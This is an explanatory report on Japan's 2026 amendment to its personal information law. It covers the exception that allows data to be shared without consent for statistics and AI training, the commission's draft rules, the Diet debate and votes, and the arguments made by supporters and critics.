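The developer might instead use the same records to give each customer a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to leave for a competitor. This still starts with a large amount of information and may use much the same software. But the result describes individual customers rather than a tendency among shoppers in general, so it fails the definition's third and fourth tests. The government told the Diet that scoring individuals and using data for personal advertising or sales do not count as making statistics.

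The chains would therefore need consent under Article 27(1), unless one of the act's other exceptions applied. Neither public notices nor a written agreement could replace that consent. If the chains had properly shared the data for the forecast and the developer later used it to produce scores, the developer would break the ban on other uses and could face an administrative fine.

It is less clear whether the exception would cover training a model on the pooled records to learn which buying patterns usually come before a customer leaves, if the developer delivered only the model. A chain could then run the model on its own customers, but that scoring would be a separate use of its own data, under the ordinary rules. The training may qualify because the model itself describes a general tendency. However, Watanabe puts AI for scoring job applicants outside the exception in principle, which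 suggests that a system's intended use matters as well as what its developer delivers. It would help companies if the commission settled this in its rules, since much commercial AI works in these two steps.

### An example: scraping public posts

A developer that copies millions of public posts to train a language model will collect some about illness, religion or criminal convictions. Under Article 30-2(1), it will no longer matter who wrote them. The developer will be able to collect a friend's post about someone's depression as well as that person's own, as long as the posts are public when it collects them, it needs them for the project and it has already published its notice.

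The exception does not cover posts that only friends can see. The developer may not use what it has collected to compile a list of people with depression or to guess a particular person's religion, because neither result is statistical. It could supply the collection to a second developer under a written agreement, but the second developer could not pass it on under the exception.

People will find it harder to protect their interests here than in the supermarket example. A supermarket's customers know which chain has their records and can look for its notices, but someone whose friend mentioned their illness online may not know that the post exists or have heard of the developer.

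### How the commission is filling in the rules

The commission turned to the detailed rules three weeks after the Diet passed the law. Its agenda paper of 31 July concerns the work to follow enactment (個人情報保護委員会, 2026). Yoshida (2026) writes in *改正個人情報保護法に備える* that the plan included a roadmap for bringing the law into force. The commission's overview of 26 August covers the matters the act leaves to cabinet orders and commission rules (個人情報保護委員会, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について*, 2026).

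The secretariat's draft of 1 October has the most detail so far on the exception. The 53-page draft is the second in a series on the basic approach to the rules, and it also has sections on contractors and data breaches. Rijo reports that the secretariat puts each proposal to the commission as a question and in several places asks what its lists are missing. The draft gives no date for the rules to take effect.

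The draft's diagrams combine requirements already in the act with others that the secretariat expects to add. The table separates them.

| Subject | What the act requires | What the commission is working out |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying activities | Analysis of a large body of information, with a result that is not about an individual | Which activities carry little risk; the draft ties them to four safeguards |
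| Public notice | Names of the parties and a description of the work, before and during handling | Further contents and the method; the draft favours one page per deal, open to search engines |
| Changes to a notice | Generally announced in advance | Which changes companies can announce afterwards |
| Agreement | In writing or electronic form, stating that Article 30-2(5) applies | Advice that suppliers check and record the planned output, the data needed and the safeguards |
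| Necessity | Only data that the work requires | Guidelines with principles and examples |
| Foreign recipients | A system that meets Japanese standards | The contents of those standards |

The commission can decide nearly all of this by itself. The secretariat's summary lists nothing about the exception that requires a cabinet order, although the cabinet will set the starting date.

#### Which activities will qualify

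The secretariat describes a qualifying activity as one that produces statistics or an AI model with no remaining link to particular individuals, and that a company carries out with four safeguards in place:

- measures against using the data for other purposes
- measures against unlawful sharing
- suitable security, including steps to stop anyone restoring the original data
- deletion of data that the company no longer needs

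The draft includes the safeguards in the definition in Article 2(13). If the final rules follow the draft, a developer without proper arrangements for deleting old data will do more than breach a duty attached to the exception. Its project may not count as making statistics at all, in which case it would have needed consent from the beginning.

The two houses of the Diet gave the commission slightly different advice about how broad the definition should be. In its supplementary resolution, the lower-house committee asked the government not to let a narrow interpretation reduce the exception's practical scope. The upper-house committee asked for a proper interpretation that would protect individuals without discouraging research and business. It also asked the government to take account of the risk that AI models might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. The secretariat reprints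 both resolutions at the front of its draft.

#### Notices that people can find

The secretariat wants companies to publish notices that are highly transparent and easy to search. Rijo writes that, under the draft, each data-sharing deal would have its own web page that names both parties and that search engines can read. The three supermarket chains would presumably need three pages. A customer could then find the deal by searching for a chain's name, which would be much harder if the chain could put the details deep in a general privacy policy.

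Both Diet committees asked the commission to follow what companies publish and to release information itself. Watanabe takes this to mean that the commission will have to compile some kind of list. A central list would be more useful to people affected by scraping than what each company publishes, since they have no company name to search for. It would also let journalists and consumer groups see which companies use the exception most.

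#### The timetable

The October draft appears to be the latest on the exception. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported in *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ 意見募集を開始* that the commission has since consulted the public on a related subject, changes to its data security guidelines, from 29 October to 27 November. The proposed examples of good practice include multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password) and tighter limits on accounts with special access. The commission had received 830 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in the first half of October.

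The consultation does not cover the statistics exception, but Article 30-2(14) applies the APPI's security duties to companies that use the exception. A developer holding several retailers' pooled records would attract hackers, so these guidelines could affect that developer as much as the rules on notices.

Yoshida, a security specialist who writes for corporate IT departments, suggests that companies identify now which of their contracts and internal rules will need to change, but wait for the commission's rules before settling the wording.

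## The bill's passage through the Diet, April to July 2026

The bill passed through the Diet between 7 April and 10 July 2026 without changes to the government's text. In the upper house, three opposition groups tried to remove sensitive personal information from the statistics exception, but a committee voted the proposal down. Critics had more success with the two supplementary resolutions, both of which were co-sponsored by parties that opposed the bill. The upper-house resolution is the more protective.

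### The lower house, April and May

The bill went before the 221st Diet, a special session. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Councillors adopted Bill amending Act on Protection of Personal Information* (2026) dates the commission's announcement of the bill to 18 March, almost three weeks before the cabinet approved it. In the lower house, the bill went to a special committee on regional revitalisation, children's policy and the digital society, which also handled the companion bill on businesses' use of state-held data. Jiji Press gives map information for developing self-driving vehicles as an example of such data.

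Committee questions began on 12 May, five weeks after the cabinet submitted the bill. Legislators asked that day whether companies could obtain unpublished medical histories, with names attached, without asking the patients. The government answered that they could, if they used the records only to make statistics. Opponents could now cite the government on this point, and many made it their main argument. According to Watanabe, the exception and its effect on medical information remained the centre of the debate in both houses.

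The committee heard expert witnesses on 14 May. Watanabe reports that witnesses in both houses warned that training a model does not make the underlying data anonymous. The upper-house committee later took up this point in its resolution.

On 21 May the committee held its closing debate and approved both bills by a standing vote. It also adopted a 14-point supplementary resolution on the privacy bill. The resolution was sponsored by four parties that supported the bill (the LDP, the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai) and one that opposed it, the Centrist Reform Alliance.

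The full lower house passed the bill on 26 May, two weeks after committee questioning began. The LDP, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People supported it, while the Centrist Reform Alliance and Sanseito opposed it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*. The LDP's large majority had assured its passage.

Jiji's short English report that day was about the new fines and did not mention AI. This suggests that the exception was not yet the main story, though one wire report is weak evidence about the Japanese press as a whole. The magazine FACTA complained in *「個情法」改悪* (2026) that such an important change had advanced almost out of public view. By July, Jiji was leading its coverage with the exception.

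The argument continued after the lower house vote. On 27 May Akira Nagatsuma of the Centrist Reform Alliance raised it in another lower-house committee, the Cabinet Committee. FACTA reports that Nagatsuma accused the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, of doing whatever businesses told him. A petition filed with the Tottori prefectural assembly on 1 June quoted Nagatsuma and asked the assembly to call on the national government to drop the amendment, or to reverse it if it became law. A month later a city councillor in Shiroi, near Tokyo, proposed an opinion statement that would have demanded consent whenever anyone hands over personal information. Such statements from local assemblies do not legally bind the Diet.

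### Why the Centrist Reform Alliance sponsored the resolution and opposed the bill

The alliance spoke against the bill on the same day it put its name to the resolution. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the bill and the resolution dealt with different stages of the reform.

The alliance objected to the exception itself. According to Watanabe, it was strongly concerned about organisations sharing sensitive information, especially medical information, without consent. Its members had repeatedly asked the government to make suppliers remove names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. The government refused to make this a blanket legal duty, so the alliance voted against the bill. It supported the companion bill, so it was not against wider use of data in general.

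The bill was certain to pass, and the resolution concerned what the commission would do afterwards. The government had said it would address much of the alliance's concern in rules and guidelines. The alliance could not stop the bill, but it could help put the government's assurances into a text that the commission would have to read. This explanation is an inference from the alliance's conduct, since Watanabe describes its positions but not its tactics.

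The alliance also had to accept wording that it probably would not have chosen. In the third point, the sponsors asked for reliable measures to prevent anyone from identifying individuals by matching data, which suited the alliance. In the next sentence, they asked the government not to interpret the exception too narrowly, which suited the parties that wanted more data for AI.

Sanseito did not join the sponsors. It opposed both bills, on the grounds of digital sovereignty and economic security.

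### The upper house, June and July

The upper house took up the bill in plenary session on 12 June. 郡山りょう事務所 (2026), the office of the Constitutional Democrat Ryo Koriyama, issued a briefing the next day that identified the statistics exception as the focus of the debate. It describes the amendments since 2015 as steps towards stronger protection, and warns that this one could shift the law towards letting data circulate without people's involvement. That history is a little selective, since the briefing's own timeline shows that the 2015 amendment also created the category of anonymised data, which companies can share more freely.

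A special committee on the digital society and the use of AI began its questions on 17 June. On 19 June it heard witnesses on the exception, medical data and profiling (using data to work out things about a person, such as their beliefs or health). Governing-party members concentrated on the value of using data and the commission's capacity to enforce the law. Opposition members asked mainly about sensitive information, the strength of the fines, and profiling.

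The committee held another session on 24 June. Watanabe describes this as the questioning before the vote, but the vote came two weeks later, on 8 July.

#### The failed amendment

The committee voted first on an amendment from the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and the small upper-house group Okinawa no Kaze. The amendment would have excluded all sensitive personal information from the statistics exception.

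A hospital would then still have needed patients' consent, or some other exception, before giving their records to an AI developer. Supermarkets could still have pooled ordinary purchase records. The effect on web scraping would have been larger than it might seem, because Article 30-2(1) covers only public sensitive information and would have had nothing left to apply to. Developers would have gone back to the older rule, which depends on who published the information, and would again have had difficulty proving that their training data contain nothing sensitive.

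The amendment would therefore have protected medical records but somewhat restricted developers who train on web data. A narrower amendment could have excluded unpublished sensitive information and left the rule on public information unchanged. It would have met the main objection from the 12 May session while restricting those developers less, but it would not have protected someone whose friend had posted about their illness.

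The committee rejected the amendment and approved the government's original text. The Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai could probably have changed the result by voting with the other opposition parties, though the lower house could then have insisted on the original.

#### How the parties voted

The LDP, the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted for the bill in committee, according to *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026) in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The Communists, the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and Okinawa no Kaze voted against it. Mikishi Daimon spoke against the bill on behalf of the Communists.

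The full upper house voted along the same lines on 10 July, making the bill law, and passed the companion bill the same day. Akahata is a party newspaper that campaigned against the bill, but its account of how all the larger parties voted matches Jiji Press's. Its article *個人情報侵害に道* (2026) also names the smaller parties that opposed the bill.

| Party or group | Lower house, 26 May | Upper house, 10 July |
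|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party | For | For |
| Japan Innovation Party | For | For |
| Democratic Party for the People | For | For |
| Team Mirai | For | For |
| Centrist Reform Alliance | Against | No group in this house |
| Constitutional Democratic Party | Part of the alliance | Against |
| Komeito | Part of the alliance | Against |
| Sanseito | Against | Against |
| Japanese Communist Party | Not reported | Against |
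| Reiwa Shinsengumi | Not reported | Against |
| Okinawa no Kaze | No group in this house | Against |
| Social Democratic Party | Not reported | Against |

Jiji's report on the lower house plenary vote does not mention Team Mirai, so the party's entry for that house comes from Watanabe's account of each party's position there. For the final vote, Watanabe cites the upper house's website and records a majority by push-button vote but gives no tally.

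No party with members in both houses is known to have changed sides between May and July, despite six more weeks of debate and a second set of witnesses.

### What the two committees asked for

After approving the bill on 8 July, the upper-house committee adopted its own 14-point resolution, sponsored by seven groups. Only four parties had voted for the bill in that committee, so at least three of the sponsors must have just voted against it. In the lower house, one of the resolution's five sponsors had voted against the bill.

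Watanabe reprints both resolutions in full. The points come in the same order, and several are almost identical. Both committees asked the government to:

- hear the public and interested organisations before the commission writes its rules
- keep studying whether to regulate profiling, given how accurately companies can now infer people's beliefs from the advertisements they view and the things they buy
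- specify in the rules when a company may take other measures instead of telling people about a data breach
- act quickly against opt-out sellers whose lists reach criminals, with emergency orders and fines
- keep studying collective suits
- give the commission more staff and money

The main differences are in the following areas.

| Subject | Lower-house committee, 21 May | Upper-house committee, 8 July |
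|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | Prevent identification by matching data | The same, with attention to what AI models can identify or infer |
| Sensitive information | Thorough security and supervision of contractors | Priority supervision by the commission, and revised medical guidelines |
| Public notices | Commission to keep track of them and publish information | Commission to monitor them, including those of foreign companies, and demand reports where needed |
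| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Consider incentives | Also research the technologies and promote their use |
| Children | Put their best interests first | Also consider age and other circumstances |
| Facial data | Clear signs near cameras and sensors | Also signs where the people being scanned will notice them |
| Administrative fines | Clear guidelines, so that businesses are not discouraged too much | Clear guidelines, and a review of the amounts and the limits on which violations count |

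#### Inference by AI models

The lower-house committee was concerned that someone could identify people in a company's data by matching it with other information. The upper-house committee added the risk that a model could do this by itself or infer sensitive facts about a person. For example, even if a developer deleted every name from a set of medical notes, a model trained on them might still connect a rare illness with a small town and an unusual job.

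Watanabe traces this addition to the witnesses who said that training a model on data does not anonymise the data. He concludes that, besides cleaning the training data, companies should test what their models reveal as part of their security duties. That would add considerable work, because a developer can check a table for names much more easily than it can check everything a model might produce.

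#### Priority supervision of sensitive information

The upper-house committee wanted the commission to focus its supervision on companies that use sensitive information under the exception. The committee left out the lower house's request for thorough security and supervision of contractors. The omission makes little difference because the amended act already imposes both duties on companies that use the exception.

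The request for staff and money is probably as important as any of the specific safeguards, although it comes last in both lists. If the commission gives one area priority without more resources, it will have less to spend on its other work, which will include monitoring public notices, running a new system of fines and supervising opt-out sellers more closely.

#### Medical guidelines

The upper-house committee asked the government to revise the guidelines on sharing medical histories to explain how the exception fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality and the ethical guidelines for medical research on people. It also asked the government to respect any special provisions in other laws and make sure businesses know about them.

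Watanabe links this point to the failed amendment. The majority kept the safeguard out of the law, and the committee then left it to the resolution, the commission's rules and the guidelines. He considers the revised guidelines the most important practical issue for hospitals and health companies. Until they are published, a hospital that meets every condition of the exception cannot be sure its doctors may hand over the records.

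#### Foreign companies

In its resolution, the upper-house committee asked the commission to monitor public notices and specifically mentioned foreign companies. The APPI already applies to many of them, so the resolution does not extend the law, but it makes it harder for the commission to monitor only domestic companies, which are easier to reach.

#### What the upper house left out

The second resolution also lacks some wording that businesses would have liked. The lower-house committee had tied its request for guidelines on fines to a concern that companies might become too cautious. The upper-house committee dropped this concern from its point on fines, and it also dropped the warning against interpreting the exception narrowly.

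The point on collective suits had a smaller change. The lower-house committee referred to harm from the "unlawful" handling of personal information, and the upper-house committee omitted that word. Watanabe treats the two versions as essentially the same, and the difference may be accidental. Read literally, though, the later wording would let the government consider remedies for people harmed by a company that obeyed the law.

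Watanabe says the second house's resolution is typically more detailed because legislators there can build on issues that have already come up. In this case, another reason is probably that a larger share of the resolution's sponsors opposed the bill.

### What a supplementary resolution can compel

Neither resolution is part of the law, so they do not bind companies, and the commission cannot fine anyone for ignoring them. They make requests of the government, in wording that has changed little over the years. When a lower-house committee approved the original APPI in 2003, it adopted a resolution that the government "should" take appropriate measures on a list of points. Another committee used much the same wording in its April 2025 resolution on a bill to promote AI.

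A resolution also cannot bind a later Diet. In 2003 the committee asked the government to avoid excessive regulation when deciding which low-risk holders of personal information to exempt from the APPI, but the act now covers businesses of every size.

A request becomes binding only if the commission writes it into rules, which it can do only where the act gives it that power. The act lets the commission decide which activities are unlikely to harm people and what companies must publish, so the resolutions could have a real effect on both. The commission would find it much harder to exclude all sensitive information from the exception by rule, because the Diet considered and rejected that change. The act itself sets the amounts of fines and lists the punishable violations, so changing either would take another amendment.

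The commission's independence also limits the government, which can provide staff and money but cannot simply tell the commission what to write. In the first point of each resolution, the committee asked the government both to respect that independence and to make sure the rules reflect the opinions it hears.

Resolutions can still influence a regulator, because officials have to return to the same committees for future bills and budgets, and legislators can ask them what they have done about each point. Watanabe calls the upper-house resolution the finished version of a "homework list" for the rules and guidelines, and advises companies to prepare for what is on it.

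The secretariat's draft of 1 October gives some support to that advice. Its proposals for searchable notices and for safeguards against restoring the original data correspond to the third point of each resolution, and it also covers breach notices, the subject of the tenth point. However, the commission had been considering some of these measures long before the Diet debate, so the resolutions may have confirmed its plans more than they changed them. The medical guidelines will be a better test, as the upper-house committee asked for them and the lower-house committee did not. In October the secretariat postponed guidelines and the detailed rules on fines to later meetings.

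### Promulgation and the timetable

The government promulgated the amendment on 17 July 2026 as Act No. 56 of 2026, a week after the final vote. Watanabe sets out when its provisions take effect:

- **17 July 2026:** provisions that let the government prepare cabinet orders and other detailed rules.
- **17 January 2027:** some of the penalty provisions. They include a penalty of up to ¥100,000 for a recipient that lies when an opt-out seller asks who it is or what it wants the data for.
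- **By 16 July 2028, on a date the cabinet will choose:** the main part of the act, including the statistics exception, administrative fines, and the rules on facial data and contractors.
- **On a separate date, also set by cabinet order:** provisions that have to be coordinated with other laws.

A company that scrapes sensitive information or pools customer records in 2027 can rely on the exception only if the cabinet has brought it into force by then. The exception and the fines for abusing it are in the same part of the act, so both should take effect at the same time.

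The fines will not apply to anything a company did before they take effect. A company that has already given notice or obtained consent for facial data in a way that meets the new standard will not have to do so again, and there are similar arrangements for children under 16. There is no such arrangement for contractors, so Watanabe advises companies to begin with their long-term outsourcing and cloud contracts, which may still be running when the new rules take effect.

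The amendment also requires further reviews every three years after it takes effect. If the cabinet uses the full two years, the first will fall due around 2031. The government told the Diet that it would look at figures such as how many notices companies publish under the exception and how often the commission issues guidance, recommendations and orders. Watanabe expects the review to return to profiling, the scope and size of fines, and collective suits.

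## The case for the exception: government, supporting parties and business

The commission argued, mostly before there was a bill, that asking for consent does little to protect people when the result doesn't describe any particular person. The digital minister made the economic argument that Japan needs the data to build its own AI. Business groups welcomed the idea but worried that narrow definitions and paperwork would make the exception hard to use.

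### The commission's argument about consent

The commission's secretary-general explained the reasoning to the government's study group on data use on 27 January 2026. According to the minutes (デジタル行財政改革会議, *第16回データ利活用制度・システム検討会*, 2026), the secretary-general contrasted a developer that analyses many records to find tendencies with a company that uses records to sell someone a product, or to rate people and discriminate against some of them. The secretary-general thought it reasonable for the law to treat these uses differently because their risks differ.

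Taken together with the commission's papers of 2025, the argument has four steps, and each needs a premise that somebody could dispute:

1. Consent exists to protect people from what a company might do to them with their data, such as refusing them a loan. This assumes that losing control over one's data is not a harm in itself.
2. Statistics, and AI models that count as statistics, have no link to any individual, so making them has no such effect. This assumes that the finished model contains nothing about particular people and that the company does nothing else with the data along the way.
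3. Asking for consent therefore adds little protection. This assumes that something other than consent keeps the company to its stated purpose.
4. Asking also has a cost, because companies can't pool their data if they must first get an answer from every customer. This assumes that they can't manage with data they may already share, such as anonymised records.

The commission's own hearings cast some doubt on the premise about control. In late 2024 it asked scholars and organisations about four risks: that companies evaluate and select people, that companies approach people directly, that others learn private things about people, and that people cannot control their own data. According to the commission's summary, most participants thought all four were relevant and wanted a balanced response. The argument deals well with the first two, since the exception permits neither, but it is weaker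 on the other two. If a hospital hands named records to a developer, the developer's staff may be able to read them, whatever the finished model contains, and the patients have had no say in where their records went.

One respondent in the commission's 2025 collection of opinions agreed that the law should consider direct effects on people, but wanted it to be based on a right to decide about one's own information. In doubtful cases, a law based on that right would probably require a company to justify relying on an exception, whereas one based on effects would require critics to point to a likely harm.

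Supporters could reply that consent wasn't protecting people well. Another respondent wrote that the APPI had given consent great weight without enough checking of whether it protected anyone, and had required it even where it served no protective purpose.

The existing treatment of statistics also helps their case. In an opinion of 15 April 2025, Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, cited the commission's official Q&A, which says a company need not list turning data into statistics among its stated purposes for using personal information. A supermarket can therefore already add up its own customers' purchases without announcing it. In the supporters' view, three supermarkets doing the same calculation together create little extra danger, as long as nobody uses the pooled records for anything else.

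The commission's secretary-general told the study group that it was very important to guarantee that the final user keeps to the permitted purpose. The commission chose to begin monitoring this through public notices, so that companies would have to account to the public for which data they use and why. The secretary-general also described the APPI as a general law that sets a minimum. Stricter rules or guidance could apply to particular industries or kinds of data, and industry bodies accredited by the commission could set standards of their own.

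### A conditional route or a looser rule

In the Diet, the government emphasised the limits of the exception, such as the exclusion of personal scoring and advertising, and said that the rules on sending data abroad would not change. In *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*, Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) describes the result as an additional route with high transparency and tight constraints, which companies should not understand as a relaxation of the rules. Watanabe writes that the amendment as a whole is neither simply deregulation nor simply tighter regulation.

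That is a fair description of what companies have to do, since the new route comes with its own duties. But the rule is looser for the people whose data they use, because a company that used to need their permission no longer does. In January, the commission's secretary-general spoke of "relaxing" the consent requirement for collecting sensitive information. *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*, by the lawyers Tanaka and Wachi of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, also discusses the exception under the heading of deregulation. The amendment seems to remove one safeguard and add several others, and whether people end up better protected depends on how well the new ones work.

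### The minister's competitiveness argument

Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto said that using sensitive personal data without consent was important for developing domestic AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines*. He said the bill balanced this aim with stronger protection for children's and facial data and with the new fines.

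Developers of general-purpose AI models often collect sensitive data by accident. The secretary-general told the study group that software copying web pages picks up some sensitive information even when developers set their filters carefully. Developers of medical models need such data because the models are meant to learn about illness. The minister in charge of the bill, a former emergency doctor, gave the Diet the example of images used to follow pancreatic cancer over time, and added that such work does not need the patients' names.

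These examples explain why developers want the data, but the competitiveness argument holds only if the exception helps Japanese developers more than their foreign rivals. The law itself gives Japanese developers no such advantage, since foreign companies can also use the exception if they meet Japanese standards.

Any advantage would therefore have to come from elsewhere. Japanese developers may have closer ties to the hospitals, shops and factories that hold the data. Legal uncertainty may also hurt a small company more than a large one with many lawyers. Both are plausible, but neither appears in Matsumoto's argument as Digital Watch reports it.

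### Why the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted yes

Four parties supported the bill in the lower house: the two governing parties, Team Mirai and the Democratic Party for the People. Watanabe gives the same explanation for all four, that they accepted the case for using more data and in return wanted proper rules and guidelines and effective enforcement.

The Democratic Party for the People showed in its questions that it shared some of the opponents' worries. In the lower house, its members were among those who asked about companies linked to foreign intelligence services and about Japan becoming a "digital colony". In the upper house, they were among those who raised the danger of discrimination through profiling, for instance by combining parents' incomes with children's school results. Sanseito had similar fears about foreign companies and voted against the bill.

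The Democratic Party for the People was presumably more satisfied with the government's answers. The government said security duties and cooperation with foreign authorities would prevent an uncontrolled flow of data abroad. It also said the APPI's existing ban on improper use could cover AI that encourages unlawful discrimination.

Even the LDP wanted more safeguards than the bill contained. One of its lower-house members proposed guidelines for particular fields, starting with medicine. The member also wanted suppliers to tidy their data before sharing it, recipients to delete what they don't need, and the government to recommend privacy-enhancing technologies. Rules and guidance could cover all of this, so the LDP could support these measures without changing the bill. The Centrist Reform Alliance wanted some of the same measures but would not vote for an act that left them out.

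### What business asked for and what it got

Businesses had been asking for looser consent rules since the start of the review. In April 2024 Keidanren and seven other business groups complained that the APPI had accumulated too many overlapping categories of data, and that companies struggled to tell which duties applied to which category. They feared that a review every three years would keep adding regulation before companies had made progress in using data.

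Later that month the Digital Agency, the government body for digital policy, presented views it had gathered from businesses and experts. These businesses and experts objected to the rule that keeps pseudonymised records inside one company, and suggested allowing businesses that handle only such data to carry out statistical analysis and supply it to others. They also wanted the law to recognise the performance of a contract, legitimate interests and the public interest as alternatives to consent.

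The amendment goes further than the request about pseudonymised data, because it lets companies pool records without a general duty to remove names first. It also waives consent for many uses that a contract requires. But it has no general ground of "legitimate interests", which in European law lets a company weigh its own reasons for using data against the effect on the person.

Keidanren set out its detailed requests in an April 2025 opinion. It welcomed the commission's rethinking of the law, which it had requested, but complained that most of the practical details were still missing. The table compares its main requests on statistics with the act and the secretariat's October 2026 draft.

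| Keidanren's request, April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No restriction to "general-purpose" results | The definition in the act has no such restriction |
| A clear statement of which AI development counts | Left to the commission's rules, which are still in draft |
| Confirmation that research comparing patients by disease or treatment counts | Not in the act; the rules or guidelines could provide it |
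| Notices that may describe recipients in general terms | The act requires names; the draft favours a separate page for each deal |
| No notice for collecting sensitive information that is already public | The act waives consent but requires a notice |
| Permission to pass data on to others who will only make statistics | The act generally forbids it |

Keidanren got the exception but did not get its way on several of the conditions attached to it. It was especially concerned about early-stage projects, in which companies are still testing whether an idea works and may not want competitors to know who their partners are. It suggested that the supplier of the data could supervise the recipient instead of the companies having to publish notices. Another respondent feared that notices would attract criticism or hostile press coverage and stop harmless projects. This could happen, but the commission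 wants companies to answer to the public, and they can hardly do so if the public hears of a project too late to object.

The Japan Association of New Economy, which represents many internet companies, also told the commission in April 2025 that using data was important for Japan's industrial competitiveness. It wanted the commission to test its proposals against the uses companies had in mind, because small differences in wording could decide whether those uses were possible. The association was still collecting examples from its members and said it might submit more opinions.

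JEITA, the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association also submitted opinions in early 2025, but the commission summarized the submissions without attribution, so theirs can't be identified. Respondents who spoke for AI developers wanted the commission to consult companies that build large language models before it wrote the rules. One wanted a recipient's standard terms to count as the written agreement once the supplier had accepted them. Another asked whether the exception would cover web-tracking data that do not identify anyone by themselves, and Article 31-3 now extends it to such data.

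By January 2026, some of the business attention had moved to the companion bill on state-held data. Keidanren's representative told the study group that industry was disappointed not to get an entirely new law on data use, but would now concentrate on making the most of the more modest scheme. Keidanren wanted the government to consider a new law again if the amended APPI blocked uses that were strongly needed. Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer in the group, thought the changes to consent were considerable progress, but warned that the APPI's concepts were becoming too complicated for the public to understand. The business groups had made a similar complaint in 2024.

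Business was much less enthusiastic about fines and collective suits. Keidanren left enforcement out of its April 2025 opinion, saying the subject needed separate and careful discussion.

### The fear of a narrow reading

The business respondents worried most that the commission would interpret "making statistics" too narrowly. One of those who wanted AI treated as statistics by default also asked the commission to consult companies and experts and then quickly identify any exceptions.

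Some concerns were technical. One respondent noted that removing every trace of personal information from a trained model may be difficult. If even a small remnant disqualified a project, developers would have to anonymise all their data before training, and strict anonymisation could leave the model with too little to learn from or make its statistics less accurate. The respondent wanted developers to be able to use the data if they took measures to stop the finished model from revealing personal information. Another respondent thought the 2025 proposal did not reflect how developers work, because it seemed to require them to guarantee in advance that nothing would leak.

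Other respondents said it was unclear whether "making statistics" included what a model learns after its release, what it learns from users' prompts, or fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular task. Some also worried that the ban on other uses might extend to the model itself. A retailer could then lawfully train a model to forecast demand but be allowed to use it only for the purpose announced at the beginning.

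Even a lenient definition can have a narrow effect if cautious companies interpret it too strictly, as JEITA said they had done with the duty to keep records of data sharing. A hospital's legal department, for example, may well refuse a project that the commission would have allowed. To prevent such caution, JEITA asked the commission in 2024 to explain in writing what each new rule was for.

The lower-house committee warned against a narrow interpretation, but the secretariat's October draft builds safeguards into the definition, which gives companies some reason to worry. The draft also gives them clearer instructions, which most of them had requested.

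### The evidence that consent rules hold back Japanese AI

Supporters had good evidence that consent rules create legal obstacles to pooling records and scraping the web, but these obstacles do not necessarily stop developers. One respondent told the commission in 2025 that developers were already training AI on large amounts of material from the internet, including personal information, and wanted the law not to cause confusion over this. For these developers, the exception may reduce legal risk more than it increases the supply of data.

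The drug industry's representative gave the study group a more specific example. The health ministry and the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, the representative said, hold data that often go unused. Patients had agreed to further use, but it was unclear whether this included use by industry, so the holders hesitated to release the data. The representative hoped that the exception and the companion bill together would solve the problem. This is direct testimony that doubts about consent keep useful data out of research, although it includes no figures and concerns publicly held medical data, not training data in general.

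The other evidence is weaker. In slides from April 2025, the commission said that demand for analysis across companies was growing, but gave no figures. The cabinet's AI plan, as quoted in the commission's policy paper, does not estimate what easier consent rules would achieve. In March 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy sent the government a list of regulations that it said were hindering the use of AI. Its first example was a system that predicts, with about 80% accuracy, behavioural and psychological symptoms in people with dementia from their vital signs, surroundings and care records. The developer had already built the system in a state-funded project and was trying to bring it to market, so the example does not show that consent rules prevented anyone from training a model.

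Members of the study group acknowledged the shortage of examples, though they were mainly discussing the companion bill. Keidanren's representative accepted that there was too little evidence of need to justify an entirely new law. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, recalled that it had been hard to identify companies' needs for data. A consumer representative said people had often blamed the APPI for holding back the use of data, and hoped that companies would come forward with projects once the obstacle was gone. The legal scholar Tomohiko Tatsumi pointed to another obstacle, saying that earlier efforts to open up government data had failed partly because nobody knew what data the authorities held or how they had organised it.

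The exception may still have a large effect. Companies may not plan projects they believe are illegal, so a shortage of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. The public notices should eventually provide a better test. If many companies publish notices for projects that pool data they could not previously share, consent probably was a serious obstacle. If most notices describe scraping that developers were already doing, the exception will mainly have made that scraping safer for them.

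## The case against the exception: lawyers, privacy advocates and opposition parties

Supporters of the exception mostly talked about the end product, statistics or a model that describes nobody in particular. Critics worried more about the period before that, when another organisation holds people's records without their knowledge, possibly with names attached. Most critics wanted a narrower exception with more duties, and only some rejected it altogether.

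### Who wanted changes and who rejected the exception

The Constitutional Democrats had the most detailed list of changes. On 13 June Koriyama's office set out four demands for the upper house:

1. The commission should report its rules on what counts as making statistics to the Diet in advance, so that the Diet can examine them.
2. The law should require companies that share data without consent to delete names and addresses, share as few items as possible and take steps against re-identification.
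3. People should receive individual notice, be able to refuse, and have effective ways to make a company stop using their data or erase them.
4. Medical and other sensitive information should keep a higher level of protection, including advance certification, audits, and duties of secrecy with criminal penalties.

Supermarkets could still have pooled their purchase records on these terms, but it would have taken more work and left out customers who refused. The office's sources include an assessment of the bill by Rengo, Japan's largest trade union confederation. In July the party backed a blunter amendment that would have removed sensitive information from the exception entirely.

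The Centrist Reform Alliance took a similar position in the lower house. According to Watanabe, its members wanted pseudonymisation to be the rule for medical information and wanted companies to start using privacy-enhancing technologies.

The Communist Party rejected the exception. In an editorial on 25 June, its newspaper Akahata said that sharing people's data without their consent should not be allowed, and argued that the bill violated privacy as a fundamental human right. Mikishi Daimon, a party member in the upper house, also wanted legal limits on AI that violates people's rights, instead of leaving the matter to businesses. More safeguards would not fully satisfy the party, because it mainly objects to the lack of consent.

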